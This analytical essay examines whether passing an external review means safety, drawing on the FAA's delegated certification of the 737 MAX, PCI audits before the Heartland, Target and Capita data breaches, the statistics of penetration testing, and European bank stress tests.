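The Special Committee had reached a much milder verdict eight months earlier. Its five members found that the FAA had decided appropriately which parts of the MAX's certification to keep rather than delegate. They called delegation in general an appropriate and effective tool and warned that dismantling it could make flying less safe. But they accepted that commercial and safety priorities could conflict inside an ODA, and asked the FAA and industry to address concerns about undue pressure.

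The House investigators spent 18 months on the case and obtained internal records. The Special Committee worked for six months, mainly through briefings and interviews, and its mandate was to improve the process, not to find fault. It did not examine MCAS technically or investigate the accidents. The House report is therefore a much better source on what happened at Boeing, despite its partisan authorship. But the House staff looked only at Boeing's ODA, so their findings cannot show that delegation fails at other manufacturers.

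The investigations largely agreed that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. The main dispute was over whether that process was adequate. The Special Committee and the inspector general both found that the process had been followed, and the Special Committee gave the FAA credit for this. The House majority accepted that the aircraft might well have complied with the rules, but considered this the most damning fact because a compliant aircraft had crashed twice in less than five months.

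The international panel that had reviewed the MAX's flight controls in October 2019 took a position between the two. It was chaired by Chris Hart, an NTSB veteran, and included members from the FAA, NASA and foreign authorities. AVweb's *Review Panel* quotes the panel's conclusion that, if the FAA is sufficiently involved, "the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety". But on the MAX, the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved to independently assess how Boeing proposed to certify it.

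### Would FAA staff have passed MCAS too?

FAA staff with the same documents would probably have approved MCAS, because to a large extent they did. They reviewed the software as part of the flight controls before delegating the certification plan for those controls. They flew the MAX with MCAS on and off, and agreed with Boeing that a malfunction would look to pilots like a runaway stabiliser. Boeing's assumption about how quickly pilots would react matched FAA guidance, so an FAA engineer had no obvious reason to reject it.

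In an earlier case, lithium batteries caught fire on two Boeing 787s in January 2013, and authorities grounded the model for three and a half months. The NTSB found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the most severe effects of a battery fire, and that the FAA had missed the omission when it reviewed the assessment. A regulator that checks a manufacturer's analysis can easily miss a danger the analysis leaves out.

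But if the FAA had kept responsibility for certifying the flight controls to the end, its engineers might have seen better documents. An FAA engineer who still had to sign the stabiliser analysis in December 2016 would have had a reason to ask what had changed since the last version, and could have refused to sign until Boeing completed the missing parts. DOT OIG found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident. The FAA's flight-test staff already had some of the necessary knowledge. Insurance Journal (2020) quotes the inspector general's criticism of poor communication between Boeing and the FAA and among the FAA's offices.

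The ODA rules also did not force the FAA to reduce its oversight. A submission published by the Senate Commerce Committee argues that the agency could have retained any item on the MAX and supervised it closely. On this view, the FAA's failure to use its powers mattered more than delegation itself. That seems mostly right, though an agency with so few engineers can keep only a small part of the work and depends on the manufacturer to tell it which part.

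Delegation probably contributed to the failure mainly by keeping information at Boeing. The engineer who asked about the single sensor worked close to the design, and an FAA reviewer might never have thought of the question. If the rules had required unit members to report such doubts to the FAA, delegation might have helped prevent the crashes. The Special Committee recommended clearer guidance on how and when unit members and FAA specialists should talk directly, which would address this weakness better than changing the number of delegated plans.

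### The case for delegation

The best argument for delegation is still the FAA's shortage of staff. The agency relies on about 7,500 private individuals and organisations for certification tasks, more than five for each member of its certification staff. Without them, aircraft with new safety features would wait much longer for approval.

The people who know most about a new flight-control system usually work for the company that designed it. The Special Committee reported that FAA and industry specialists both believed engineers who leave industry for the regulator gradually lose touch with the latest technology. The US Congress told the FAA to delegate more in both 2012 and 2018.

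Supporters of delegation often point to the safety record. Deaths on American airlines fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in the 1996 fiscal year to 0.6 in 2019. Manufacturers approved parts of their own designs throughout that period, first under older arrangements and then under ODAs, so extensive delegation is evidently compatible with very safe flying.

The record is weaker evidence than it looks, though. The 2019 fiscal year ran from October 2018 to September 2019 and included both MAX crashes. With about a billion passengers, a rate of 0.6 per 100 million means roughly six deaths. The 346 people who died on the MAX are not counted because they were flying on Indonesian and Ethiopian airlines, although the FAA had certified the aircraft. The death rate for American airlines also depends on pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers, so we cannot tell from it whether the same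 aircraft would have been safer if FAA staff had approved more of the design.

### The 2020 law and the door plug

The FAA let the MAX fly again on 18 November 2020, after 20 months on the ground. This time its own staff made the compliance findings on the design changes, according to HSToday. Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act the following month. The act allows larger fines for manufacturers that put undue pressure on unit members, and required an expert review of delegation at makers of large aircraft.

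In February 2021 the FAA collected $5.4 million of the penalties that Boeing had risked under the earlier settlement, because the company had missed its improvement targets and some managers had not given enough priority to compliance. Boeing paid another $1.2 million to settle two cases of alleged pressure on unit members. These amounts were tiny for a company whose gross profit had reached nearly $20 billion in 2018, so they probably did little to change its managers' incentives.

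In 2019, after the second crash, the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, the final check before delivery, and began issuing them itself. It did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of quality problems in production.

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Fortune (2024) reported that investigators found bolts meant to hold the panel had been missing since repairs at Boeing's factory. This was a production fault unrelated to MCAS. But the FAA had been issuing the certificates for all new MAX aircraft since 2019, so its inspectors must have cleared this one. They presumably could not see the missing bolts in a final inspection. The accident is a good reason to doubt that having the FAA issue the certificates instead of Boeing is enough by itself.

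The expert review that Congress had ordered came out the next month. The FAA panel had read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and conducted over 250 interviews. It found that senior managers and other employees had very different views of the company's safety culture. ODA unit members were among those who doubted that they could report problems without retaliation. Boeing had reorganised how it managed the ODA since the crashes, but fear of retaliation still affected how well unit members could do their work, according to AVweb's *Report Raps Boeing Internal Safety Oversight*.

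The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing, seven to the FAA and two to both. The FAA accepted them all in September 2024.

A month later the inspector general criticised the FAA's supervision of Boeing's factories in an audit, DOT OIG's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues Are Not Effective* (2024). The FAA did more audits than its minimum between 2021 and 2023, but the inspector general questioned whether they could establish that Boeing was following the rules and the approved designs, according to the Anchorage Daily News (2024). The agency also still had trouble handling allegations of pressure on unit members.

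### Boeing gets some authority back

After the door-plug accident, the FAA limited Boeing to 38 new MAX aircraft a month. It gradually raised the limit, reaching 47 in the summer of 2026.

The FAA also began to return the final checks to Boeing. From September 2025, the two issued airworthiness certificates for the MAX and the 787 in alternate weeks. On 17 July 2026, the FAA announced that Boeing could issue all of them again from the following week. Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that the FAA's inspectors and Boeing's had been making similar findings. Bryan Bedford, the FAA's administrator, said that government inspectors could now concentrate on finding defects earlier in production.

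The weekly turns are the closest thing to a direct comparison between a company's delegates and the regulator's staff. The similar findings are encouraging, and Bedford's plan makes sense after an accident in which the final check came too late. But Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was comparing their work with its own, and they may be less strict without that comparison. The two groups' findings could also match if both missed the same hidden fault.

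The comparison provides almost no evidence about delegated approval of designs. Inspectors who issue airworthiness certificates accept the approved design as given. The members of Boeing's unit who judged the MCAS documents had to decide whether the design itself was safe, and no similar trial has compared them with FAA staff on that kind of question.

The FAA approved the 737 MAX 10, the largest version of the aircraft, on 20 October 2026. OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) reports that the plane had gone through extensive safety reviews and thousands of hours of test flights. Airlines expect the first deliveries in the coming months.

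The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations that the Department of Transportation's inspector general made in 2021, and the inspector general lists two as still open. One is for the FAA to better document its decisions when it evaluates pilot training and the operation of a new aircraft. The other is for it to update the rule for changed designs to deal with new technology added to old models, as MCAS was to the 737.

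## Security assessments and penetration tests before data breaches

The payment-card security standard is private. Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and the Japanese network JCB created the PCI Security Standards Council, which writes the standard, and each network enforces it on the companies that handle its cards. A company hires and pays its own assessor. Trustwave, a Chicago firm that dominates this business, cleared the payment processor Heartland in April 2008 and the retailer Target in September 2013. Thieves then stole tens of millions of card numbers from each company. At Heartland, their malware was already on the office network during Trustwave's assessment.

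### What the assessor examines

Trustwave's assessment of Heartland began in January 2008 and was done partly on site and partly remotely. The assessors interviewed 18 employees and read 17 documents, finished their report in March and updated it in April. The report covered the standard's twelve groups of requirements. Where Heartland could not meet a requirement as written, an appendix described the alternative protection the company used, known as a compensating control.

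Visa publishes a list of payment processors and similar firms that have passed a security assessment. Every page of the list carried a warning that an assessment was a "snapshot" and did not guarantee that the controls stayed in place. The next full assessment comes a year later. In between, an approved vendor must scan the company's systems for known weaknesses at least once a quarter. The company must also have a penetration test once a year.

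An assessor looks only at systems that handle card data or connect to systems that do. Companies therefore try to keep their card systems on a separate network, which makes the data safer and leaves less to assess. The assessment then depends on the networks really being separate. If the office network connects to the card network, it should be assessed too, but an assessor who believes the two are separate has little reason to look there. The rules made the company ultimately responsible for deciding what to include in the quarterly scans.

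### Heartland, 2008

Heartland handled card payments between shops and banks, and was the sixth-largest American company in that business, according to Electronic Payments International. It processed cards on one network and used another for email and other office work, and the attackers came in through the office network.

| Date | What the attackers did | What Heartland's examiners did |
|---|---|---|
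| August and September 2007 | Had not yet broken in, but a payroll application on the office network was already vulnerable | Trustwave ran its scans without the payroll application |
| Late December 2007 | Planted malware through the payroll application | Heartland's own staff noticed within two days but did not remove all of it |
| January to April 2008 | Still had malware on the office network | Trustwave assessed Heartland and found it compliant |
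| 14 May 2008 | Reached the card network, on the earliest known date | |
| October 2008 | Lost their access | Visa warned Heartland about fraud on 27 October |
| March 2009 | | Visa took Heartland off its list of compliant companies |

Counts of the stolen cards range from 88 million to about 130 million.

The attackers took about four and a half months to get from the office network to the card network. When Trustwave signed its report, there was probably no malware on the card network. But Trustwave could have found the way in. Investigators later identified at least three connections between the two networks, and Trustwave itself had mentioned remote access to the card network in three entries in its report's appendix. An expert hired by Heartland's insurers argued that these entries should have led the assessors to examine how well the networks were separated.

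According to an internal Trustwave email, Heartland told Trustwave's assessors that it had discovered a vulnerability, but not that somebody had already used it to plant malware. A Trustwave employee and the insurers' expert testified that evidence of a break-in would have made the assessors work much more carefully.

Robert Carr, Heartland's chief executive, told the Minneapolis Star Tribune that Trustwave's report was full of "glaring errors" and had missed an entire data centre (*Clean reviews preceded Target's data breach, and others*, 2014). But Carr also said that even a correct assessment would probably not have prevented the theft. This is somewhat more credible because he had a strong incentive to blame Trustwave. Heartland had known about the payroll application's weakness since December and still failed to remove the attackers.

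The omission from the 2007 scans probably mattered less than it first appears. A Trustwave employee testified that a scan might or might not have detected this kind of flaw, and the August scan report contained a similar warning. There is also no direct evidence that the payroll application was connected to the card network at that time. The missed connections in 2008 are the more serious failure, because the standard's first requirement was to keep a firewall between public-facing systems and card data.

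### Target, 2013

KrebsOnSecurity (2014), the website of the journalist who first reported the Target breach, traced it to login details stolen from Fazio Mechanical Services, a Pennsylvania refrigeration contractor. Fazio had access to Target's network for billing, contracts and project management.

*A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a US Senate Commerce Committee staff report, uses press reports and technical analyses to date the breach. The attackers entered Target's network on 12 November (15 November according to Krebs's sources), about six weeks after Trustwave had cleared the company. They had stolen Fazio's login details at least two months before that, so they probably already had a working password when Trustwave finished its assessment at the end of September.

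By the end of November the attackers had put malware on most of Target's tills. The malware copied card details from each till's memory before the till sent them on for payment. The attackers took about 40 million card numbers and the names, addresses or other personal details of up to 70 million customers.

The assessment was unlikely to reveal any of this. Target told investors that the assessor had found "the portion of our network that handles payment card information" compliant. Fazio was a separate company with its own computers, and it logged in to a system that handled invoices. The Senate staff could not establish how the attackers got from that system to the tills. A former member of Target's security team thought the contractors' system was probably not fully isolated from the rest of the network.

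It is debatable whether the contractor's access broke the standard. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told KrebsOnSecurity that the standard did not require a separate network for payments. It did require anyone connecting from outside, including contractors, to prove their identity with more than a password. The Senate Commerce Committee staff read this as a rule about payment networks and noted that the billing system was technically not part of one. But if the attackers could reach the tills from the billing system, the two were connected in practice and the assessor should have considered both.

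Target also had a good chance to stop the theft after the attackers were inside. From 30 November, its security software issued urgent alerts as the attackers installed the programs for sending out the stolen data. The first data left on 2 December. Target's staff did not act on the alerts and had not allowed the software to delete malware automatically. The Senate staff suggested that Target's staff might have assumed the alerts were false if the system produced many false alarms.

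An assessor can confirm that a company owns monitoring software and has a policy of reading its alerts, but will find it much harder to assess, two months ahead, whether somebody will respond to an alert on a particular Saturday in November.

### The suits against Trustwave

According to the Star Tribune, by 2014 at least seven Trustwave clients, including Target and Heartland, had suffered a breach after a clean review. One was the payment processor RBS WorldPay, which passed its review in July 2008. About three months later, a gang used data stolen from the company to take more than $9.4 million from cash machines in 12 hours. WorldPay's general counsel said the assessment "might have been a little less than stellar", and the company did not hire Trustwave again.

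Several people in the industry told the newspaper that Trustwave's assessments were lax. A former assessor, speaking anonymously, said that he had completed about one a week, and that an employee earning $100,000 a year could make another $30,000 to $50,000 by writing as many reports as possible. Trustwave declined to comment. His account would explain errors like the missing data centre, but most of Trustwave's thousands of assessments were followed by no known problem. Visa and Mastercard kept the list of merchants and their assessors secret, so outsiders could not compare Trustwave's record with its competitors'.

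Customers, banks and insurers have tried to make Trustwave pay for some of the losses. Two banks sued both Trustwave and Target in March 2014. According to Silicon UK's *Trustwave Gets Sued*, they alleged that Trustwave had scanned Target's network on 20 September 2013 and found no vulnerabilities, and that it was monitoring the network around the clock during the theft. If the second allegation was right, Trustwave's responsibility went well beyond its assessment, because a firm that is monitoring a network during a break-in has much less excuse for missing it than one whose work ended in September.

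Another suit followed the theft of about two million card numbers from the processor Euronet, discovered in December 2011. Trustwave's contract with Euronet covered scans, compliance assessments and penetration tests. Euronet paid about $6 million in damages. Its insurer paid Euronet's claim and then sued Trustwave. JD Supra (2016) reports that a Delaware judge dismissed the claims that Trustwave had given an implied warranty of accuracy, because the law did not support them and the contracts disclaimed such warranties. She let some other claims continue. A federal judge in Illinois dismissed a South Carolina taxpayer's suit over a breach at the state's revenue department because she had not shown that thieves took her own data.

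In the largest case, two insurers that had paid Heartland $30 million demanded the money from Trustwave in 2018. Dark Reading's *Insurers Sue Trustwave for $30M Over '08 Heartland Data Breach* quotes Trustwave's reply that it had not managed Heartland's security and that Heartland had never made a claim against it. In 2019 a Delaware court dismissed most of the insurers' claims because they had come too late, leaving only a contractual promise to cover certain losses in dispute.

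In March 2024 the court refused to decide the rest of the case without a trial because it found real disagreement over whether Trustwave had worked with proper care and whether its mistakes had caused the losses. The contract for the 2008 assessment limited Trustwave's liability to the fees Heartland had paid, which the insurers put at $80,000. The judge held that this limit was enforceable if it applied to the insurers' claim, but did not decide whether it applied. Trustwave had discarded its working papers, which would have been the best evidence of what its assessors checked.

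Heartland's total costs from the breach reportedly reached $148 million, or 1,850 times those fees. The judge pointed out that an assessor who had to cover its clients' losses would have to charge like an insurance company. This is a good reason to limit liability, but it also shows how little financial backing the assessment had.

### Were any of the victims compliant?

The card industry's main defence of the standard was that no company had been breached while following it. Bob Russo, general manager of the PCI Security Standards Council, said repeatedly that he knew of no theft of card data from a company that was compliant at the time. Michael Petitti, Trustwave's marketing chief, wrote in The Green Sheet's *Extending security beyond assessments* (2009) that Trustwave had investigated more than 400 thefts and found no compliant victims. Visa said much the same in a statement that the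 blogger Dissent reproduced from a trade magazine in *Pointer* (2009).

Many of these companies had nevertheless passed an assessment. Visa's presentation on American merchants, *Breach Findings for Large Merchants* (2015), lists a completed assessment before the incident among the common features of the breaches. The industry's claim refers to the verdict that investigators reach after the theft, which replaces the assessor's.

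Visa removed Heartland and RBS WorldPay from its list of companies that complied with the security standard "based on compromise event findings", according to CU Times' *Visa Pulls Heartland From Security Standard Compliant List* (2009). Heartland argued that Trustwave's report proved its compliance. Visa rejected this because the investigation after the breach was more thorough and found that the vulnerable payroll application and the connections between the networks violated the standard.

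Visa was probably right about Heartland. But if investigators always look harder at companies after a breach, they will find violations there that an ordinary assessor would have missed anywhere. An invented example shows how far this can go. Suppose that investigators check 200 separate points, and that a typical company meets each one on any given day with a probability of 97%. If the points are independent, the chance that the company meets all of them is:

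0.97^200 = 0.23%

Now suppose that the standard is useless, so thieves are just as likely to succeed against compliant companies as against others. Among 400 victims, investigators would still expect to find only about one that was fully compliant:

400 × 0.0023 = 0.9

They would find none about 40% of the time. Trustwave's 400 cases are therefore compatible with a standard that prevents every theft and with one that prevents none. In reality, lapses probably cluster in badly run companies, which would leave more companies fully compliant than in this example. But to learn much from the 400 cases, investigators would have to examine a similar number of companies that had not suffered a breach, just as thoroughly, and see how many were compliant.

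Hindsight makes the problem worse because investigators know how the thieves got in, and the standard is broad enough that most ways in will violate some part of it. In a presentation, Visa (2013) matched common weaknesses with the requirements they violate, such as missing firewall rules under requirement 1. If a firewall fails to keep thieves out, an investigator can conclude that the company had not configured it as the standard requires.

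*Three processors breached, all claim to have been compliant* (2009), a post on the same blog as *Pointer*, reports that the blogger asked the council in February whether a company could ever count as compliant if its firewall failed to protect card data. By late March the blogger had received only an automatic reply. If the answer is no, a compliant company cannot, by definition, suffer that kind of breach, so the council's claim provides no information about how well the standard works.

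Companies seem to expect to be found non-compliant after a breach. Target told investors that it would probably be found non-compliant, despite its clean assessment in September, because companies that suffer breaches almost always are. Card networks can fine companies for violations. Electronic Payments International suggested that Visa may have removed Heartland and RBS WorldPay from its list of compliant service providers mainly to protect itself in future lawsuits.

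Visa tries to keep assessors from investigating their own mistakes. Under its *Data Compromise Reporting Requirements*, a firm that assessed or scanned the breached company in the previous three years cannot conduct the official investigation. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't prevent hindsight bias, because the new investigators know that a breach has happened.

#### The case that controls lapsed

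Petitti had a reasonable explanation for how a company could pass and then turn out to be non-compliant. He wrote that companies often stopped following procedures after the assessor left, or that somebody changed the settings on equipment or let it fall into disrepair. For example, the standard requires companies to review their security logs every day. An assessor can check that the written procedures include this review, but the company has to carry it out for the rest of the year.

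Target's unanswered alerts are a good example of a control that existed but did not work when it was needed. A company that prepares for an assessor's annual visit will probably be at its best that day. John Sawyer, a security engineer writing for Dark Reading after the Heartland breach, wondered what would happen if the scans came at random times instead. Companies could not prepare for random scans, so the results would help show how common these lapses are.

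Lapses after the assessment do not explain the Heartland breach very well. The payroll application was vulnerable before the 2008 assessment began, the malware was on the office network throughout it, and the final report mentioned remote access to the card network. The assessors could therefore have seen at least part of the problem. At Target, the weak separation between the contractors' system and the tills probably also existed in September, six weeks before the attack.

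The council's spokesman offered a different defence after the Target breach: "Compliance does not equal security." That is true, and much more modest than Russo's claim. But if compliant companies can be insecure, thieves should sometimes breach one. Investigators found no such case in more than 400 investigations, most likely because they hardly ever consider a breached company compliant.

### What a clean penetration test means

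How much a clean report from a penetration test means depends on how likely the testers were to find what was there. If a network has k flaws and the testers find each one independently with probability p, the chance that they find none is (1 − p)^k. With three flaws and an even chance of finding each, it is:

(1 − 0.5)^3 = 12.5%

On these assumptions, a network with many flaws rarely gets a clean report. With ten flaws, the chance is below 0.1%. Testers much more often find some flaws and miss others. In the example with three flaws, the chance that they find all three is also only 12.5%, so a company that fixes everything in the report will still have at least one of the original flaws in 87.5% of cases.

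Assuming that testers find each flaw independently makes the test look more reliable than it is. Suppose that half of all testers know a technique that reveals all three flaws, and the rest would find none. Each flaw still has a 50% chance of being found, but the chance of a clean report, in which all three are missed, rises from 12.5% to 50%. Hiring the same testers again would not help, since they would miss the same flaws, but a different team might find them.

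Time also limits what a penetration test can find. Heartland's attackers took four and a half months to get from one network to the other, while a penetration test often lasts a week or two. If the testers in the earlier example had less time and only a 20% chance of finding each flaw, the chance of a clean report would be just over 51%.

Scope can matter even more, because p is zero for any system that the testers may not touch. Target could hire people to attack its own network, but it could not authorise them to break into Fazio's computers. Companies also commonly forbid testers to do anything that might interrupt live systems. Criminals don't follow these rules, but companies have good reasons for them, since a test that shuts down a shop's tills in December could cost more than many thefts.

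A reader commenting on KrebsOnSecurity's article described a penetration test that nearly produced a clean report for a company's card systems, the most important part of its network. The testers had easily taken over the office systems, but almost everything they tried against the card systems failed and set off an alarm. Then one of them wondered whether the administrators used the same passwords on both networks. They did, and the testers got in without triggering any alarm. The story is second-hand, but it shows how much a test's result can depend on whether a tester thinks to try one more thing.

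The same reader pointed out that the card standard's next version required a penetration test of the separation between card systems and the rest of the network. The council published that version in November 2013, the month the attackers entered Target. Such a test addresses the weakness at both Heartland and Target much more directly than an assessor's review of how the networks are supposed to be arranged.

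Good examples of a breach soon after a clean penetration test are hard to find, because companies rarely publish the reports. Lawsuits do not always make them public either. Trustwave's contract with Euronet included penetration tests, but the 2016 ruling concerned warranties and other contract terms, so it is not evidence that the tests found nothing. In the best-documented recent case, the testers found the weakness.

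### Capita: 139 tests and a known weakness

Capita, a British outsourcing company, runs pension schemes and other services for businesses and government. In March 2023 attackers stole its data on more than 6.6 million people. In October 2025 Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined Capita £14 million, down from the £45 million it had first proposed. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of Capita's penetration tests.

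Capita carried out 139 security tests between March 2022 and March 2023. None covered the systems affected by the attack, because those systems did not meet Capita's criteria for a test. Capita could not show that anyone had ever tested the systems from which the attackers took data. These included the systems of its pensions business, which accounted for more than 5.7 million of the people affected.

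Tests elsewhere in the company had found the weakness that mattered in the breach. Administrators could use their most powerful accounts on ordinary servers, where an intruder might be able to steal the login details and take control of much more of the network. Testers reported this in August 2022 and again in January 2023, when they found it in a different business unit and rated it a high risk. In February 2023, a repeat of the August test found that the problem was still there.

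The attackers entered Capita's network on 22 March 2023 and gained access to a powerful administrator account about four and a half hours later. The ICO concluded that they had probably obtained it in much the way the testers had warned about, and Capita acknowledged that the methods were similar. Capita fixed the weakness from the January report the day the attack began, but only in the unit the testers had examined. The finding from August was still unresolved.

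Time limits would have made little difference in this case, because testers working on the affected systems could have found in an afternoon what the attackers found. Testers working on other systems had already found the same thing.

Capita argued that it was firmly committed to penetration testing and had scanned the affected business units for vulnerabilities. The ICO replied that scans do not replace penetration tests. Capita also said it could not analyse all its test reports together, because its business units managed their own tests. But its written policy required every unit to send its reports to a central security office, which was supposed to record the weaknesses and follow up on the repairs.

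The ICO concluded only that sharing the results across the company would probably have increased the chances of a repair before the attack. Restricting administrator accounts across a network of that size is complicated and expensive, and seven months is not a long time to do it. Capita had also been missing its own targets for responding to security alerts since at least September 2022. It took two days to isolate the first infected device, and by then the attackers had established themselves elsewhere on the network.

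The ICO accepted that a single test of the whole company might not be feasible, which made it more important for Capita to apply the findings from one unit to the others. ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025) advises other organisations to share penetration-test findings throughout the company. Capita quickly introduced the basic restrictions on administrator accounts while recovering from the attack, and the ICO saw no practical reason why it could not have done so earlier.

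## How much a pass lowers the odds of failure

Seven Trustwave clients are known to have suffered a breach after a clean review, out of thousands of assessments. If the total were 3,000 (the real figure is not public), that would be one known breach for about every 430 passes. The count of seven may be too low, because *Clean reviews preceded Target's data breach, and others* found these cases by comparing Visa's public list of payment processors with a database of known breaches, and had no such list for shops.

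Even a complete count would not show how much a Trustwave pass lowered the odds of a breach. That would also require the breach rate among similar companies that were assessed by another firm or not assessed at all. A rate of one in 430 would be excellent if one in 100 of those companies suffered a breach, but a Trustwave pass would be a warning sign if only one in 2,000 did. A firm that does half of all assessments will have about half of the breached companies among its clients, even if its work is as good as everyone else's.

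A single failure after a pass proves that passing does not guarantee safety. Failures can also suggest what to check elsewhere, such as the separation between networks, which was weak at Heartland and Target. But a list of failures doesn't show how many companies passed with the same weakness and never had a breach.

### A worked example

Suppose that 100 organisations want to do something risky and 10 of them are dangerous. A test flags six of the dangerous ones and none of the safe ones. Of the 94 that pass, four are dangerous:

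4 ÷ 94 = 4.3%

Before the test, each organisation had a 10% chance of being dangerous, so a pass cuts that chance by more than half. This makes the test useful, but people who hear that an organisation has passed probably imagine a figure much closer to zero.

If the six flagged organisations stop, every later disaster will involve an organisation that passed. This would be true even of a test that caught 99 out of 100 dangerous cases, so the fact that a failed bank had passed its stress test is very weak evidence against the test.

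The risk that remains after a pass also depends on how many of the organisations tested were dangerous to begin with. If 50 of the 100 were dangerous and the test still caught 60% of them, 20 of the 70 that passed would be dangerous, or 29%. An untested organisation from the first group would be much less likely to be dangerous than one from the second group that had passed.

Now suppose that each dangerous organisation causes one unit of harm, on average, if it goes ahead. Without the test, the expected harm is 10 units. With the test, the six flagged organisations stop and the other four cause 4 units. But a pass may also make people bolder. Managers may hold smaller reserves, or customers may hand over more money. If the organisations that pass take *k* times as much risk as before, and harm rises in proportion, the expected harm is 4*k*. The benefit of the test is gone when:

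4*k* = 10, so *k* = 2.5

Above 2.5, there is more harm with the test than without it. The break-even point is 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) for a test that catches a share *s* of the dangerous organisations, so it is about 1.4 if the test catches 30% of them and 10 if it catches 90%.

This calculation assumes that safe organisations stay safe however much risk they take. Some would become dangerous, so the break-even point would be lower. However, the calculation also leaves out the value of the additional activity, which is presumably worth something.

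To work out how much a pass lowers the odds of failure, one would need to know how many dangerous cases the test catches and how people behave after a pass. Hardly anyone has measured both, but several studies cover every bank or website in a large group, including those that never got into trouble.

### Ranking the banks in the 2011 test

*Testing Macroprudential Stress Tests* (Acharya, Engle and Pierret, 2014) compared the official results with a benchmark that uses only public market data. Its sample for the 2011 European test contained the 53 publicly traded banks.

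The benchmark imagines a 40% fall in world share prices over six months. From past share prices, it estimates how much of its market value each bank would lose, while its debts stay the same. A European bank falls short if its remaining market value is less than 5.5% of that value plus its debts. Take an invented bank with debts of 95 and a market value of 5 that would halve in the crisis:

5.5% × (95 + 2.5) − 2.5 = 2.9

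This bank would need to raise 2.9. Under the benchmark, the 53 real banks would have needed €886 billion in 2011, compared with €1.2 billion in the official test. A large gap is unsurprising because the benchmark's scenario was far harsher, but two reasonable tests should still rank the banks in roughly the same order.

The official stress test and the benchmark ranked the banks in nearly opposite order. The rank correlation between the two sets of capital shortfalls, counting a surplus as a negative shortfall, was −0.79, on a scale where 1 means identical orders, 0 unrelated ones and −1 reversed ones. Some of this comes from size, because a large bank can have both a large official surplus and a large shortfall on the benchmark. Among the 15 largest banks, there was no significant correlation.

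The volatility of the banks' shares after the test is a better check on the risk weights. Large European companies' shares lost about 21% in the second half of 2011, so the banks went through real stress soon after the test. If regulatory risk weights measure risk, banks with higher average risk weights should have had more volatile shares in those six months. The rank correlation was −0.14, so the risk weights did not help predict which banks' shares would be volatile. The benchmark's measure of risk had a rank correlation of 0.54 with volatility.

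The comparison favors the benchmark, since it uses share prices to predict share prices, and volatile shares tend to stay volatile. But this doesn't show that the risk weights were sound. Acharya and colleagues also point out that banks with low risk weights tended to have the least capital for each euro of assets, so a mistake in the weights did the most damage at those banks.

The official capital ratio was somewhat more informative than the risk weights. Banks with a higher core tier 1 ratio after the adverse scenario tended to have slightly better share returns over the next six months, with a rank correlation of 0.29. The correlation was 0.34 for the benchmark's version of the ratio, but only 0.21 for capital divided by total assets, the measure on which Dexia looked so weak. The 2011 results therefore probably contained a little information about which banks would do badly.

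### From €2.5 billion to €115 billion

In July 2011, the stress test found a shortfall of €2.5 billion. In December, the European Banking Authority recommended that banks build up €115 billion of additional capital, in what it called the capital exercise. Most of the difference between the two figures does not reflect what the July test had missed.

The capital exercise raised the required core tier 1 ratio from 5% to 9%, applied stricter rules to trading risks, and added a buffer for government debt. Unlike a stress test, it had no adverse scenario. The buffer made up about a third of the €115 billion total, which also included €30 billion for Greek banks. Dexia would have passed the July test even with a 9% pass mark, but Acharya and colleagues calculate that this change alone would have raised the shortfall of their 53 banks from €1.2 billion to €139 billion, using the same loss estimates.

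The pass mark may have been low because announcing many failures could have started a panic. European regulators had no clear plan for providing capital to banks that failed the test. The United States had such a plan for its 2009 test, which found that 10 of the 19 largest banking companies needed $75 billion in total. The Treasury was ready to supply whatever they could not raise from investors.

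The loss estimates were also better than the tiny shortfall suggests. In Acharya and colleagues' conference slides (2013), the rank correlation between losses in the official test and those in the benchmark was 0.83 for 2010 and 0.76 for 2011. An earlier version of the study concludes that both sets of projected losses related well to banks' actual losses when conditions worsened. Large banks lose more in any scenario, so some of this agreement is trivial.

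When projected revenue is subtracted from losses, the correlation for 2011 falls to −0.48. Bank size may explain part of this too, because large banks also earn more. But the drop fits the suspicion that generous income forecasts spoiled a fairly good estimate of losses. Acharya and colleagues mainly blame the next step, in which the official test used risk weights to decide how much capital each bank needed.

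### Checking a scenario that never happened

Stress tests are hard to check against reality because the adverse scenario almost never occurs. In *Back-testing European stress tests*, Camara, Pessarossi and Philippon (2017) found a way to check the 2014 European test, which covered 123 banks.

Each bank had to project its loan losses under both a normal and an adverse scenario. The difference shows how sensitive the bank thinks its losses are to the economy. Suppose a bank expects to lose 0.6% of its loans if the economy grows by 2%, and 1.2% if it shrinks by 1%. If growth turns out to be 1%, the bank's figures imply losses of about 0.8%, which one can compare with the losses in its accounts. The actual study used growth, inflation and unemployment in 28 countries.

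The projections performed well. For 2014 they explained 43% of the variation in how far banks' losses differed from the normal scenario, and for 2015, 21%. Shares of the banks that looked most sensitive in the test also moved more when economic news was better or worse than forecasters expected. The projection errors did not favour large or state-owned banks.

Banks from countries with weak banking systems, especially Italy, tended to lose more than their projections implied. Camara and colleagues call the bias modest, but it is worrying because it made the test slightly too lenient on the weakest banks, where errors matter most.

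Camara and colleagues got much poorer results when they applied the same method to the 2011 test. Most of the predictive power came from the normal scenario, which was too optimistic, and the projections explained little of how losses differed from it. The published data for 2011 were less detailed, which may account for some of the difference. They also attribute the difference to the European Central Bank's closer checking in 2014 and to the rescue arrangements Europe had set up by then, which made a harsh result less dangerous, as in the Irish retest.

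The good result for 2014 has limits. The next two years were mild, with growth slightly above the normal scenario, so the study mainly tested how banks respond to small changes. It also left out 32 banks that were restructuring after state aid, as Dexia had been in 2011, because the test let them use different assumptions.

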